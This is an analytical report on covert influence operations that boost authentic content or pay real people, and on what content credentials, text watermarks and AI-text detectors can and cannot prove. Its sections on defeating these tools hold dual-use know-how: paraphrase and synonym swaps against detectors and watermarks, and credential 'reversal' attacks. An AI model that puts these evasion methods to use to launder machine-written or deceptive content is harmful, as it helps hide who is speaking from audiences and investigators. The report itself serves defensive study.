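# Content provenance and influence operations that use real people and authentic content

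## What is a covert influence operation, and which parts of it can be checked?

A covert influence operation is an organised attempt to shape opinion while hiding who is behind it. Governments run such operations against foreign publics and sometimes against their own citizens. Domestic political groups and commercial firms run them too. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has reported since 2017 on the operations it finds. By August 2026 it had counted networks from 81 countries, aimed at audiences in at least 135.

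Content provenance is information about where a piece of content came from and how someone made or edited it. The tools that supply it include watermarks (hidden signals that an AI system places in what it generates) and cryptographically signed records of a file's history. These tools are much more useful against an operation that fakes a photograph or floods a site with machine-written posts than against one that uses real material.

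ANO Dialog, an organisation that the Moscow city government founded in 2019, used real material in the United States. According to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), it worked with a Russian public relations firm to promote Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, to Americans. One thing their network of disguised accounts and Pages did was boost Reuters and Politico articles about him. The articles were genuine. A reader who checked would have found that Reuters and Politico had indeed published them, and would have learned nothing about who had paid for the extra push. (The campaign had cruder parts as well. It planted flattering pieces on "pay-to-play" news sites, and it ran surveys to measure whether Americans viewed Dmitriev positively.)

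Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, wrote in *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that most of what coordinated campaigns share "isn't provably false" and would be acceptable political talk if it came from authentic audiences. He wrote that the deception lies in hiding the organisation behind a campaign, making the campaign look more popular or trustworthy than it is, or evading enforcement.

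Content is authentic if it is what it appears to be, such as a real person's post or a genuine news article, however anyone uses it. Curation means choosing which existing content to show, boost or ignore. Newspaper editors curate, as does anyone who reposts an article, and there is nothing wrong with that in itself. Curation becomes part of a covert operation when the person choosing hides who they are or whom they work for. Operators also curate to disguise their accounts. Meta described a Russian network aimed at Hungary whose Pages had posted legitimate news, some of them starting months before the campaign, so that they would look established when it began.

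A paid intermediary is a real person, such as an influencer or freelance social media manager, whom a sponsor pays to publish or promote something without the audience knowing who the sponsor is. Sometimes the intermediary does not know either. Meta's *Q2/Q3 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) describes two such campaigns in sub-Saharan Africa, which local freelancers ran, probably for clients in Russia. Meta thought that in most cases the freelancers did not know who was ultimately paying them.

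Laundering means passing material through a more trusted person or outlet to hide its source. One Russian network invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute", and uploaded fabricated papers by fictitious authors to real academic hosting sites, where they would sit beside real research. A long-running Iranian operation used invented journalists and students to pitch its stories to real outlets, but Meta judged those pitches largely unsuccessful. A Meta spokesperson told Axios that none of a more recent Iranian network's approaches to politicians and newsrooms had worked (*Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists*, 2026). An influencer paid to pass on a sponsor's message is both a paid intermediary and a launderer.

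### Actor, behaviour and content

In *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (2019), Camille François, then at the social network analysis firm Graphika, divided deceptive campaigns into three components. Manipulative actors are the people who knowingly run a campaign and conceal their identity and intent. Deceptive behaviour is the set of techniques that make a few people appear to have the impact of many, such as automated accounts, paid engagement and troll farms. Harmful content is the material itself, such as a deepfake, a false cancer cure or a stream of harassment.

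She pointed out that American public debate in 2019 was mostly about actors (such as which accounts were Russian trolls), while technology companies had focused on behaviour and governments worried about content. She thought governments focused on content because every user can see a post and form an opinion of it, whereas hardly anyone outside a platform can observe a pattern across thousands of accounts or trace them to an office in Saint Petersburg. As a result, she thought, regulators exaggerated the role of content.

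Current defences match her scheme fairly well. Provenance tools apply to content, as do AI-text detectors, which estimate from the text alone whether a machine wrote it. Platforms look for coordinated behaviour, using signals such as timing, shared links and shared infrastructure. Sponsor disclosure rules, which require that the audience be told who paid for a message, concern the actor. The match is loosest for content, because François was writing about harm, while a watermark or signed record bears only on origin. A person can write a harmful lie without AI, and an accurate article can include an AI-made illustration.

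Who can do the checking also differs from one component to the next. Anyone with a copy of a file can try a provenance check on it. Behaviour is mostly visible only to the platform, and François called the gap in information between platforms and everyone else "immense". Identifying the actor is harder still, even for the platform. François and douek (2021) recount in *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* that Twitter attributed 228 accounts to Russia in January 2018 and decided a year later that they were more likely Venezuelan. Sometimes evidence about the actor comes from outside the platform and could not be found by inspecting posts. In Moldova in 2025, according to the BBC's *How Russian-funded fake news network aims to disrupt election in Europe* (2025), an undercover reporter filmed the co-ordinator of a paid posting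 network asking someone on the phone to bring money from Moscow for salaries.

### Coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Much of the public evidence about these operations comes from Meta, so it matters how Meta defines them. The company introduced the term coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) in July 2018. For years the term covered joint attempts to steer public debate towards a strategic end, provided that "fake accounts are central to the operation". Meta's *Q1 2025 Adversarial Threat Report* (2025) still uses that wording. The August 2026 report defines CIB as involving "coordinated networks of assets working together to mislead people using false identities", where an asset is an account, Page, Group or similar. Meta's policy page, *Inauthentic Behavior*, also requires that the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic.

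Both versions require deception about who is speaking, but neither requires the content to be false, harmful or machine-made. Meta has stated alongside both that it acts on behaviour, whatever the network posts. Under either definition, the Reuters articles about Dmitriev are irrelevant to whether the network broke the rules.

"False identity" covers more than "fake account", since a real person logged in under their own name can run a Page that poses as a local newspaper. The new definition seems to fit that case better than the old one did. It also drops the reference to manipulating public debate, so a network no longer needs a political purpose to qualify.

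The rule has also narrowed. Its list of forbidden deceptions once included lies about an entity's purpose, the popularity of content, and who owns or controls an asset. The current list covers identity and origin, and evasion of enforcement. Suppose a hidden sponsor pays someone to post under their own name, from their own account. That person conceals the payment without lying about their identity, so the current text alone gives little basis for acting against them.

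Gleicher said in 2019 that when fake accounts were central to an operation, Facebook would also remove the authentic accounts directly involved. Meta also has a less serious category, inauthentic behaviour, for people who mainly want to increase the distribution of content, often for profit. Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report* (2020) distinguishes it from CIB by the lack of any serious effort to build a false identity.

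### Takedown reports

A takedown report is a company's public account of an operation it removed, including the number of accounts and followers and the amount spent on ads. In a typical entry, on the Russian network in Hungary, Meta reports removing 6 Facebook accounts and 4 Pages. About 15,200 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators spent around $1,400 on ads, mostly in US dollars. Meta also gives the network's origin (individuals in Russia), how Meta found it (its own investigation), its tactics (Pages posing as Hungarian and Ukrainian media, with proxy servers to disguise location) and its message (attacks on the Tisza party before the election). Meta publishes technical indicators, such as the network's web domains, in a public repository for other investigators.

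Meta's investigators write these reports, often with outside help. OpenAI's staff tipped off Meta about the Burke Institute, and a French government agency's research contributed to one of the African cases. Platforms have also let outside groups such as Graphika see some networks before removal and publish longer analyses. David Agranovich, Meta's director of threat disruption, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that the reports help journalists, officials and other companies expose the same threats across the internet.

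A follower count does not measure how many people an operation persuaded, or even how many of the followers are real people. In its entry on a for-hire network in Israel, Meta reports that about 248,000 accounts followed the network's Instagram accounts. But the same operators ran clusters of automated accounts to inflate engagement, and Meta does not say how many of the followers were real.

A bigger problem is which operations get into the reports at all. Someone has to notice the operation. It then has to fit the company's definition, and the company has to decide to publish. François and douek found leaks at each of these points:

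- Twitter put an operation into its public archive only if it could reliably attribute it to a state. A campaign with no such attribution could lose its accounts and leave no trace in the archive.
- By October 2021 Twitter had added nothing to the archive for about eight months, though its investigators were still removing operations.
- No platform published detailed information on the operation that targeted the French election of 2017, because regular disclosure did not yet exist. French researchers preparing for 2022 had no public examples to study.
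- Facebook presented its 2020 report on plain inauthentic behaviour as the start of a series. A year later there had been no second one.

Facebook committed in its monthly CIB reports to covering every network it had removed, but outsiders could not verify that it did so. Meta now states on its policy page that the reports are "not meant to cover the entire universe of enforcements".

Platform disclosures lean towards the operations that platforms are good at catching and willing to describe. François and douek observed that most of the accounts in these disclosures were fake, and one reason they give is that publishing data on fake accounts raises fewer privacy worries than publishing data on real people. If a company defines the operations it targets by their use of fake accounts, its reports will also be full of fake accounts however operations actually work. The same caution applies to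 Meta's ranking of the countries where networks originate, with Russia at 53 networks, Iran at 41 and China at 14, and to its 2026 assessment that behavioural detection "remains effective". Meta bases that assessment on the networks it disrupted, and nobody knows how many it missed.

### Four combinations of content and account

Whether a machine made the content and whether the account holder is real (a real person posting as themselves) are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers have occurred. The table sorts activities rather than operations because a single operation can do several of these things at once. For example, all the CIB networks in Meta's August 2026 report used generative AI somewhere, including those that also boosted genuine journalism.

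| | Fake account holder | Real account holder |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-made content** | An Israeli for-hire network used automated fake accounts to post AI-written comments that boosted its own pages (Meta) | Moldovan recruits, promised monthly pay, learned to make political posts with ChatGPT (BBC) |
| **Human-made content** | Disguised accounts promoted Reuters and Politico articles about Kirill Dmitriev (Meta) | Freelancers and established media Pages in Africa carried political ads, probably for Russian clients (Meta). *Hardest for both defences* |

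Both defences have something to detect in the top left cell. Provenance tools might pick up the AI-written comments, and the accounts are fake. For the Reuters articles, only the accounts provide evidence of the operation.

The Moldovan example mostly belongs in its current column. The recruits were real people, offered 3,000 lei (about $170) a month, and their trainers warned them against using too much AI so that posts would feel organic. But some of the accounts posed as news outlets, and *Kremlin's Digital Army*, an undercover investigation by the Moldovan newspaper ZdG, describes real activists operating hundreds of accounts with fake identities. Part of the network therefore belongs in the left-hand column.

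The African example also involved some deception. Meta mentions no use of AI in its account of the campaigns, and the freelancers began with mature accounts of their own, so a watermark check or a search for invented people would have found little. In the larger of the two campaigns, however, the freelancers built Pages that posed as local news outlets and ran undeclared political ads. They placed the same or nearly the same ad, often within two days of each other, with the same odd spellings to get past filters ("fr@nce", "4ng0la"). After Meta removed them, many came back through fake accounts. The established African media Pages that sold advertising space to anyone who messaged them involved the least deception, and Meta connected them to the campaign because their ads had the same themes and misspellings. A freelancer who had used one real account, written each post from scratch and not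 returned after being removed would probably have given Meta very little to report.

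## What can a content credential, a watermark or an AI-text detector prove?

Content credentials are signed records of a file's history. Like watermarks and AI-text detectors, they provide evidence about how content was made, but what that evidence can prove depends on the tool.

### Content credentials

Content credentials follow C2PA, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Adobe's editing software writes them, as do many AI image generators and some cameras. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to do so in October 2023. Making and checking a credential takes four steps:

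1. The camera, editing program or AI tool writes a manifest, which is a list of claims about the file. One claim might be that a particular model of camera took the picture, or that an AI tool filled in part of it.
2. The same software computes a hash of the file and puts it in the manifest. A hash is a short string that a formula derives from the file's contents, so a file with different contents gives a different string. The hash ties the manifest to that one file.
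3. The software signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognised authority links the key to a company or product.
4. Later, a validation tool checks the signature and looks for the signer's certificate on a list of trusted signers. It then computes the file's hash afresh and compares it with the one in the manifest.

Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a study for Microsoft, that a file that passes all these checks is the one the signer signed, with the signer's claims intact. They added that passing does not prove the content is true, and that how much to believe the claims depends on how much one trusts the signer. Microsoft co-founded the coalition behind C2PA, so it had no obvious reason to play down what the standard can do.

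According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the C2PA specifications make only two security claims: a conforming validator can detect tampering with the credential, and it can detect changes to the file outside an "exclusion range", a set of bit positions that the check skips. The paper also criticizes some advocates for overselling the standard, which "was not designed to determine authenticity".

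If a sponsor pays a popular video-maker to praise a politician, and she films herself on a phone that signs its recordings, her credential will be valid and everything in it will be accurate. Viewers can learn from it which device made the recording and that nobody has altered the file since, but not that she was paid for her opinion. A credential can also leave out context. For example, a credential on a genuine photograph of empty seats at a rally doesn't show that the rest of the hall was full. A signer could probably add a claim about who paid, since a manifest can hold arbitrary claims, but the person who would have to add it is the one hiding the payment.

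The reliability of a signer's claims also depends on where the signing happened. When an AI company generates an image and signs it on its own servers, an outsider has little chance to interfere. But a laptop's owner usually controls every program on it, including the one that writes the manifest. Young and colleagues warned that a manifest from such a device can pass every check and still contain false claims. The standard now grades certificates by the security of the signing device, but when they wrote, platforms had no guidance on how to show the grade to users.

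They also described "reversal" attacks, which make synthetic content look authentic or authentic content look synthetic. To pass off an AI image as a photograph, an attacker removes its marks and attaches a new credential falsely claiming that a camera took it. Up-to-date lists of trusted signers stop some of these attempts. Discrediting a genuine photograph requires no forgery. The attacker makes a trivial edit with an AI tool, and the tool signs an accurate record that AI modified part of the picture. If a platform then reduces the record to a label such as "AI-generated", the label misleads viewers. An influence operation could use this method to make people disbelieve a real photograph of a protest. Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers where the edit is, and the original image if possible, so that they can judge whether the edit matters.

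Files often have no credential to check. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a manifest evidence "when present and silent when absent". A watermark in the image can help by pointing to a stored copy of the manifest, which a checker can then recover. Young and colleagues worked through 60 combinations of results from credentials, watermarks and fingerprints (approximate hashes for finding similar files). Only 20 supported a high-confidence verdict, and in all of those either a valid manifest was attached to the file or a watermark led to a stored manifest whose hash matched the file. They expect most files to have no usable provenance until C2PA is more common. They also worry that people will come to distrust genuine footage without it, such as a bystander's video of an atrocity.

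The Microsoft study covers images, audio and video but excludes text for two reasons. A C2PA credential can only attach to text inside a container that holds metadata, such as a PDF or an Office document, which rules out social media posts. Young and colleagues also judged that text watermarks may not be robust enough for many uses, because paraphrasing weakens them and short passages give high error rates. This leaves a big gap in coverage of influence operations, which publish a great deal of text as comments, posts and articles.

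### Text watermarks

The green-list scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, is the easiest text watermark to understand. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Before each draw, the scheme uses a secret key and the preceding token to split the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then raises the scores of the green tokens slightly, so the model picks them somewhat more often. Readers don't notice the change, but someone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

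Let T be the number of tokens in a passage, g the number that are green and γ (gamma) the share of the vocabulary on the green list. If the writer did not use the key, about γT of the tokens should be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1−γ)). The detector measures how far the actual count lies above that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

With γ = 0.5, an unmarked passage of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. A passage of that length with 130 green tokens has z ≈ 4.2, and fewer than one unmarked passage in 50,000 would score that high. A post of 20 tokens (roughly 15 English words) with 13 green has the same 65% share, but the expected number is 10 with a standard deviation of about 2.2, so z ≈ 1.3. About 13% of unmarked posts of that length would contain 13 or more green tokens.

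For a fixed share of green tokens, z grows with the square root of the length, so a passage ten times as long gives a score only about three times as high. Raising the bar for short posts does not rescue the test. To keep false positives under 1% on 20 tokens, a detector has to demand at least 16 green. If the watermark makes each token green with a 65% chance, a marked post will reach 16 only about 12% of the time. (These sums treat the tokens as independent of one another, which is only roughly true of real text.)

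SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's watermarking scheme, keeps the model's token probabilities and changes the source of randomness used to choose among tokens. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) describe the method in *Watermarks Without Verification*. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual distribution, and each gets a pseudorandom score based on the watermark key and the preceding tokens. The candidates compete in a knockout tournament in which the higher score advances, and the winner becomes the next token. The scores average about one half in unmarked text and slightly more in marked text, so a detector with the key can look for the watermark by recomputing the scores and averaging them. In the scheme's "non-distortionary" setting, any single response is as likely as it would have been without the watermark.

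The watermark works only where the model has several plausible next words to choose from. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", only "Mathematica" can come next, so the key cannot affect the choice. Factual passages and computer code therefore carry a weaker signal than prose that could be worded in many ways.

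Google has marked Gemini's text with SynthID-Text since 2024. Anthropic began using its own version in August 2026, when an EU duty to mark AI-generated text took effect. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, some of which may not carry the mark reliably when a user changes certain sampling settings. OpenAI uses a different scheme, textGrain, which it first offered to developers as an option and then began rolling out in the EU. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations. SynthID is more established for images, audio and video. According to *Dream machine* (2026), Google's systems had marked over 100 billion items by May 2026, and OpenAI, the voice-cloning firm ElevenLabs and the Korean internet company Kakao had adopted SynthID.

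Few people can check a text for a watermark. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, among others. Outsiders can learn little without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) tried a published test that uses specially designed prompts to look for a watermark. The test detected one on a model he had marked himself, but in ten configurations it found none on a Claude model that Anthropic says is watermarked. A redesigned test found a shift in the Claude model's word choices, but the result was inconclusive under rules he had set in advance. Each company also has its own key, so an investigator with an anonymous post would need to try every company's detector. Text from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may carry no watermark.

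#### Missed texts and false alarms

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public SynthID-Text code on two open-weight models, with the detector set to a 1% false positive rate. It caught 39% of watermarked prose passages at 200 tokens and between 56% and 59% at 400, but did little better than chance on code. The detector simply averaged the scores, and Google and Anthropic may well do better with trained detectors. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reported that OpenAI's scheme detected about 80% of 200-token passages at the same false positive target, but 17% after a quarter of the words had changed. Someone who rewrites AI text in their own style before posting it could easily change that many words.

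The 1% figure is doubtful. In *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*, Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that actual false positive rates can be well above the advertised rate, and they traced this to two causes.

One cause is that the 1% false-positive rate promised for many schemes is an average over all possible keys, whereas a company picks one key and uses it on everything. Dao and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which 90% of keys never flag human writing and the other 10% flag a tenth of it. The average is 1%, but a company that drew a bad key would wrongly flag a tenth of human texts. They saw this pattern in their reconstruction of textGrain, where the average stayed near 1% but the rate for some keys was far higher.

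The other cause of excess false positives is calibration. The SynthID detector that Google probably uses sets its threshold from a sample of unmarked text, and the threshold is reliable only if later texts resemble that sample. On Python code, the false positive rate exceeded the limit with every key the researchers tried. Across the text and image watermarks they tested, the worst combinations of key and content produced false positive rates above 40%. A stricter threshold fixes the problem of bad keys but causes the detector to miss more watermarked texts. The researchers have no similar fix for detectors that rely on calibration, and they advise against using those detectors where a false accusation would do serious harm.

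Even a correct watermark detection does not show whether a person wrote the original text or meant it. Anthropic states that its watermark cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries the full mark because Claude chose every word, so someone who writes an honest opinion in Romanian and has Claude translate it into English will produce marked text. The absence of a mark is just as hard to interpret. A paid commentator who types a script by hand produces unmarked text, and other unmarked text might be human, heavily edited, too short for detection, or the work of another company's model.

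### AI-text detectors

AI-text detectors need no cooperation from the company that made the model, and anyone can paste a passage into one. Pangram and GPTZero, two commercial products, use classifiers trained on human and machine writing. Others, such as Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, use a language model to measure how probable the words are, since machine text tends to use more probable words.

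The best AI-text detectors do well on long, polished writing. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so any "AI" verdict had to be a mistake. Both products made very few mistakes. Counting "mixed" verdicts and accepting lower confidence raised the false positive rate about tenfold.

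Results elsewhere are much less consistent. For *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), researchers set several detectors to a 1% false positive rate on standard benchmark texts and then ran them on web pages from before the GPT-3.5 models. The real rates were higher than 1%. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) cites a study of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of documents in which false positive rates on human writing ran from 0% to 100%, with editing style as a confounding factor. It also notes that detectors are known to flag non-native speakers. Nemecek and colleagues explain why: a writer with a smaller vocabulary produces more predictable text, and these detectors treat predictable text as machine-like. (A watermark detector looks for a key and not a style, so that finding does not carry over directly.)

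Short texts are also a problem for detectors. The scores of human texts vary more as the texts get shorter, much as the average of five dice rolls varies more than the average of fifty. If only 1% of human passages cross a threshold at 200 tokens, far more may cross it at 20. If the average score also shifts with length, the false positive rate can stay low, but the detector then misses more machine text. *How Short Is Too Short?* proposes that a detector should report "not enough text" below a certain length, which seems right, although it would leave many social media posts without a verdict.

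*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of error. When the researchers cut documents to 50 words, the share of machine text that Fast-DetectGPT caught fell from 72% to 32%, while its false positive rate stayed at 1%. The share caught by RADAR, a trained classifier, rose from 24% to 74%. But at the same threshold RADAR also flagged 61% of the human texts, so most of the apparent improvement came from its tendency to label short texts as machine-written. Binoculars performed about the same at every length. Using the wrong detector on short posts could therefore mean falsely accusing most of the people who wrote their own.

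Evading a detector also takes little effort. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Text Detectors* (2025), GPTZero recognised 82.3% of texts from the Chinese model DeepSeek after an ordinary paraphrase, but only 52% after a "humanising" one. For Copyleaks, another detector, the rate fell from 81.2% to 71%. *Attacking Only Half the Data* reports that swapping about a fifth of the words for synonyms worked best against detectors that measure word probabilities and barely affected trained classifiers.

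Based on their work with images and video, Young and colleagues worry that as any detector becomes more accurate, people trust it more and its remaining mistakes do more damage.

### One flag among 100,000 posts

Suppose 100,000 posts about an election were all written by people. A hidden sponsor paid for 1,000 of them, and the rest are unpaid opinions. An investigator runs an AI-text detector with a 1% false positive rate on all the posts to find the paid ones.

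| | Paid posts | Unpaid posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as AI | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 990 | 98,010 | 99,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,000 flagged posts, 10 are paid. That is 1%, the same share as before the test, so a flagged post is no more likely to be paid than one picked at random. The odds that a flagged post is paid equal the odds before the test, multiplied by the rate at which the detector flags paid posts and divided by the rate at which it flags unpaid ones. Here both rates are 1%, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. A detector with a 0.1% false positive rate would flag about 100 posts, one of them paid. The investigator would accuse fewer innocent people, but a flagged post would still be no more likely to be paid than any other.

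A flag becomes evidence that a post was paid for if paid writers use AI more than unpaid ones do. If, for illustration, 30% of the paid posts and 10% of the unpaid ones were AI-written and the detector caught 80% of AI text, it would flag about 247 paid posts and about 8,800 unpaid ones. A flagged post would be nearly three times as likely to be paid as a random one, but about 97% of flagged posts would still be unpaid.

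A detector's flag can also mislead. If the sponsor has hired people who write in a second language, the detector may flag them more often than native speakers, and the investigator might conclude that it is identifying the hired writers. But it would flag unpaid people who write in a second language just as often.

### What platforms do with the signals

Images and video can carry both credentials and robust watermarks, but much depends on what happens at upload. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, reported that all five large platforms it had tested with 516 posts had repeatedly failed to label AI-generated content. It repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and most platforms had improved.

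Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, ran a similar test in September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street and got 17 files. They posted the files on four platforms and checked for automatic labels 24 hours later.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images | 14 of 17 |
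| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |

The platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads in September, or 61%, although 15 of the 17 files carried a machine-readable signal. The two audits used different tools and different numbers of files, which may explain part of Instagram's apparent rise from 14% to 82%. Labelling can also vary for files from a single company. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models in the March audit. In September it did not label the one OpenAI video that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, which carried C2PA data and a SynthID watermark.

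Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their posts to see which signals remained. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could still detect. Only TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. When someone saves a labelled video from one of the other platforms and posts it elsewhere, the copy will often lack both the label and the original credential.

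To see what people encounter in practice, the researchers also collected 10,722 posts using keywords such as "war", "flood" and "trump", plus a few related to AI, and examined 500 of them by hand. Of the posts they identified as deepfakes, 33% carried a label applied by the platform. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The researchers had to judge by eye which posts were synthetic and ask readers to treat the figures with caution.

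Inconsistent labelling can do harm. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which AI labels lowered belief in true claims that came with AI images and made misleading AI content without a label more believable. An operation that relies on genuine footage might benefit from the second effect, since its posts will correctly have no AI label.

### Tool failure and the wrong question

These tools fail at their own job when a platform strips a credential, a paraphrase removes a watermark, or a detector flags an honest post by someone writing in a second language. Engineers and companies can address each of these failures. Platforms could keep the credentials, companies could set stricter thresholds or give more investigators access to their detectors, and a detector could return no verdict on a 20-token post.

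A signed copy of a genuine article, such as one of the Reuters pieces about Kirill Dmitriev, would correctly pass validation, so a more secure standard would give the same result. The file contains no information about why the article kept appearing in a reader's feed.

The same is true of the 100,000 posts. A perfect AI-text detector would correctly flag none of them, because people wrote them all. It would be slightly less useful to the investigator than the flawed detector, which flagged ten of the paid posts by accident.

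## Can authentic content mislead when someone else selects it?

Someone scrolling through a feed sees a small part of what people have posted and usually takes it as a rough guide to the rest. If most of the posts about a new tax are angry, it is natural to conclude that most people dislike the tax. That conclusion is reasonable if the posts reached the feed for reasons unrelated to their content, but unreliable if someone selected them for it. Checking the posts one by one will not reveal the selection, because each post is authentic.

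### A hundred genuine posts

Suppose 100 people have each written a post about a policy, 50 against it and 50 in favour. A curator who wants the policy to look unpopular puts 20 of the posts in front of a reader, 18 against and 2 in favour. The reader starts with no idea how opinion divides, so she treats every share of opponents from 0 to 100% as equally likely. She also assumes that the 20 posts are a random sample. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, then gives her this estimate of the share of opponents:

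(18 + 1) / (20 + 2) = 19/22 ≈ 86%

The true share is 50%. (The formula is for a sample from a large pool. If she knows there are exactly 100 posts, the estimate is 87%.) She will also be very confident, because on her assumptions the chance that opponents make up half or less of the public is about 1 in 9,000. Her only mistake is her assumption about how the posts were sampled. Every post would pass an origin check, and all 20 authors would confirm that they meant what they wrote.

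A random draw of 20 from these 100 posts would include 18 or more opponents about once in 23,000 tries. But the reader can't tell how unusual her feed is unless she knows the true split. The platform has all 100 posts and could notice, although its own ranking never shows anyone a random sample either. Seeing more posts in the same proportions would mislead her further. After 36 against and 4 in favour, she would estimate opposition at 88% and be more confident in that estimate.

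### A propagandist who shares only real studies

Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, simulated the same mechanism for scientific evidence. They had the tobacco industry in mind. In 1954 a research committee that the big US tobacco companies had set up sent a pamphlet to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policy makers, stressing research that favoured the industry and questioning the rest. Part of the industry's strategy was to promote independent studies that happened to suit it. The simulation works like this:

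1. Scientists choose between treatment A, which works half the time, and treatment B, which works slightly more often, say 55% of the time. They know A's success rate, but they can't tell whether B's is 55% or 45%.
2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In each round, those who favour B test it a fixed number of times. The others use A and learn nothing new.
3. Scientists share their results with the colleagues they are connected to and update by Bayes' rule.
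4. Policy makers run no tests. They start out doubting B, hear results from some of the scientists, and update in the same way.
5. A propagandist sees every result and passes on to the policy makers only those that happen to favour A. The propagandist invents nothing and has no influence on the scientists.

In many settings, every scientist became more than 99% sure of B, the correct answer, while the policy makers became almost certain of A. Without the propagandist, the policy makers followed the scientists to the correct answer slightly later.

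The arithmetic for one of these settings, in which 20 scientists each test B ten times a round, shows why. Each success multiplies the odds that B is better by 55/45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same number. An average study has 5.5 successes and 4.5 failures, so it multiplies the odds by about 1.22. But by chance, about 26% of studies (roughly five a round) have more failures than successes, and a typical one of these cuts the odds almost in half.

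Suppose a policy maker listens to ten of the scientists. In a typical round, their studies multiply her odds on B by about 7.4 and the propagandist's selection divides them by about 24, leaving her with less than a third of the odds she started with. If she began by giving B a 25% chance, three typical rounds would bring her down to about 1%. She would have to listen to at least 16 of the 20 scientists to end up believing the truth.

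Some of the propagandist's power comes from repetition. A study can reach the policy maker twice, once from its author and once from the propagandist, and she counts it both times. Weatherall and colleagues kept this feature because repetition does add weight in real life. When they removed it, the results were qualitatively similar but the propagandist was weaker. In the setting above, nine scientists would then be enough. Repetition matters for influence operations that boost articles people may have already seen.

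Large studies and large differences between the treatments protect the policy makers, because they leave the propagandist fewer misleading results to share. With 1,000 tests per study instead of ten, fewer than one study in 1,000 would point the wrong way. Adding scientists often does not help. If a policy maker still listens to the same number of them, the extra scientists mainly give the propagandist more misleading results to share. Social media is probably similar, since a bigger platform has more genuine posts of every kind for a curator to choose from.

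Weatherall and colleagues also considered a propagandist with money for 1,000 tests. The best plan was to run 1,000 one-test studies and publish only the failures, about 450 of them. Yet selecting from other people's work often misled policy makers more, especially when the scientific community was large and the question difficult. It also cost less and carried less risk of exposure.

The simulation shows that selective sharing could work on people who reason well. It has no data on real people, who may ignore evidence they dislike or may distrust the source. The paper relies on the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway for the claim that the strategy did work for the tobacco industry.

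### What a suspicious reader can work out

The policy makers in the simulation never consider why a study has reached them. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a buyer who considers why a salesman shows him particular data. The salesman has several pieces of data about his product and wants to sell as much as possible. He can withhold any of them but cannot misreport them, and the buyer knows all this.

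Milgrom proved that in equilibrium the salesman discloses everything that matters. He could always reveal all his data, so he never chooses a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion of the product than the full data would. The buyer's estimate is therefore never too low. Since a rational buyer who understands the salesman's strategy must also be right on average, the estimate can't be too high either. The buyer assumes that any gap in the report hides bad news, so the salesman gains nothing by leaving one.

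A feed has limited room, and Milgrom covered a version of that problem as well. If the buyer can take in only a few pieces of data, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. Suppose the reader of the 100 posts knew that a curator with room for 20 wanted the policy to look unpopular. The curator would show her 20 opponents. She would conclude only that at least 20 of the 100 authors oppose the policy, and if she thought every number from 20 to 100 equally likely, her estimate would be 60%. A trusting reader with the same feed would say 95%. (The two favourable posts in the original example would be wasted on the suspicious reader. They help the curator only by making the feed look natural to someone who suspects nothing.)

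Milgrom's argument assumes that the buyer knows there is a salesman, knows what he wants, and can detect when he is withholding information. Milgrom acknowledged that the last assumption was extreme, and *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* drops it. In its example, a seller's tests are sometimes inconclusive. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent, because the buyer cannot tell him apart from one who learned nothing. In equilibrium, some information always stays hidden.

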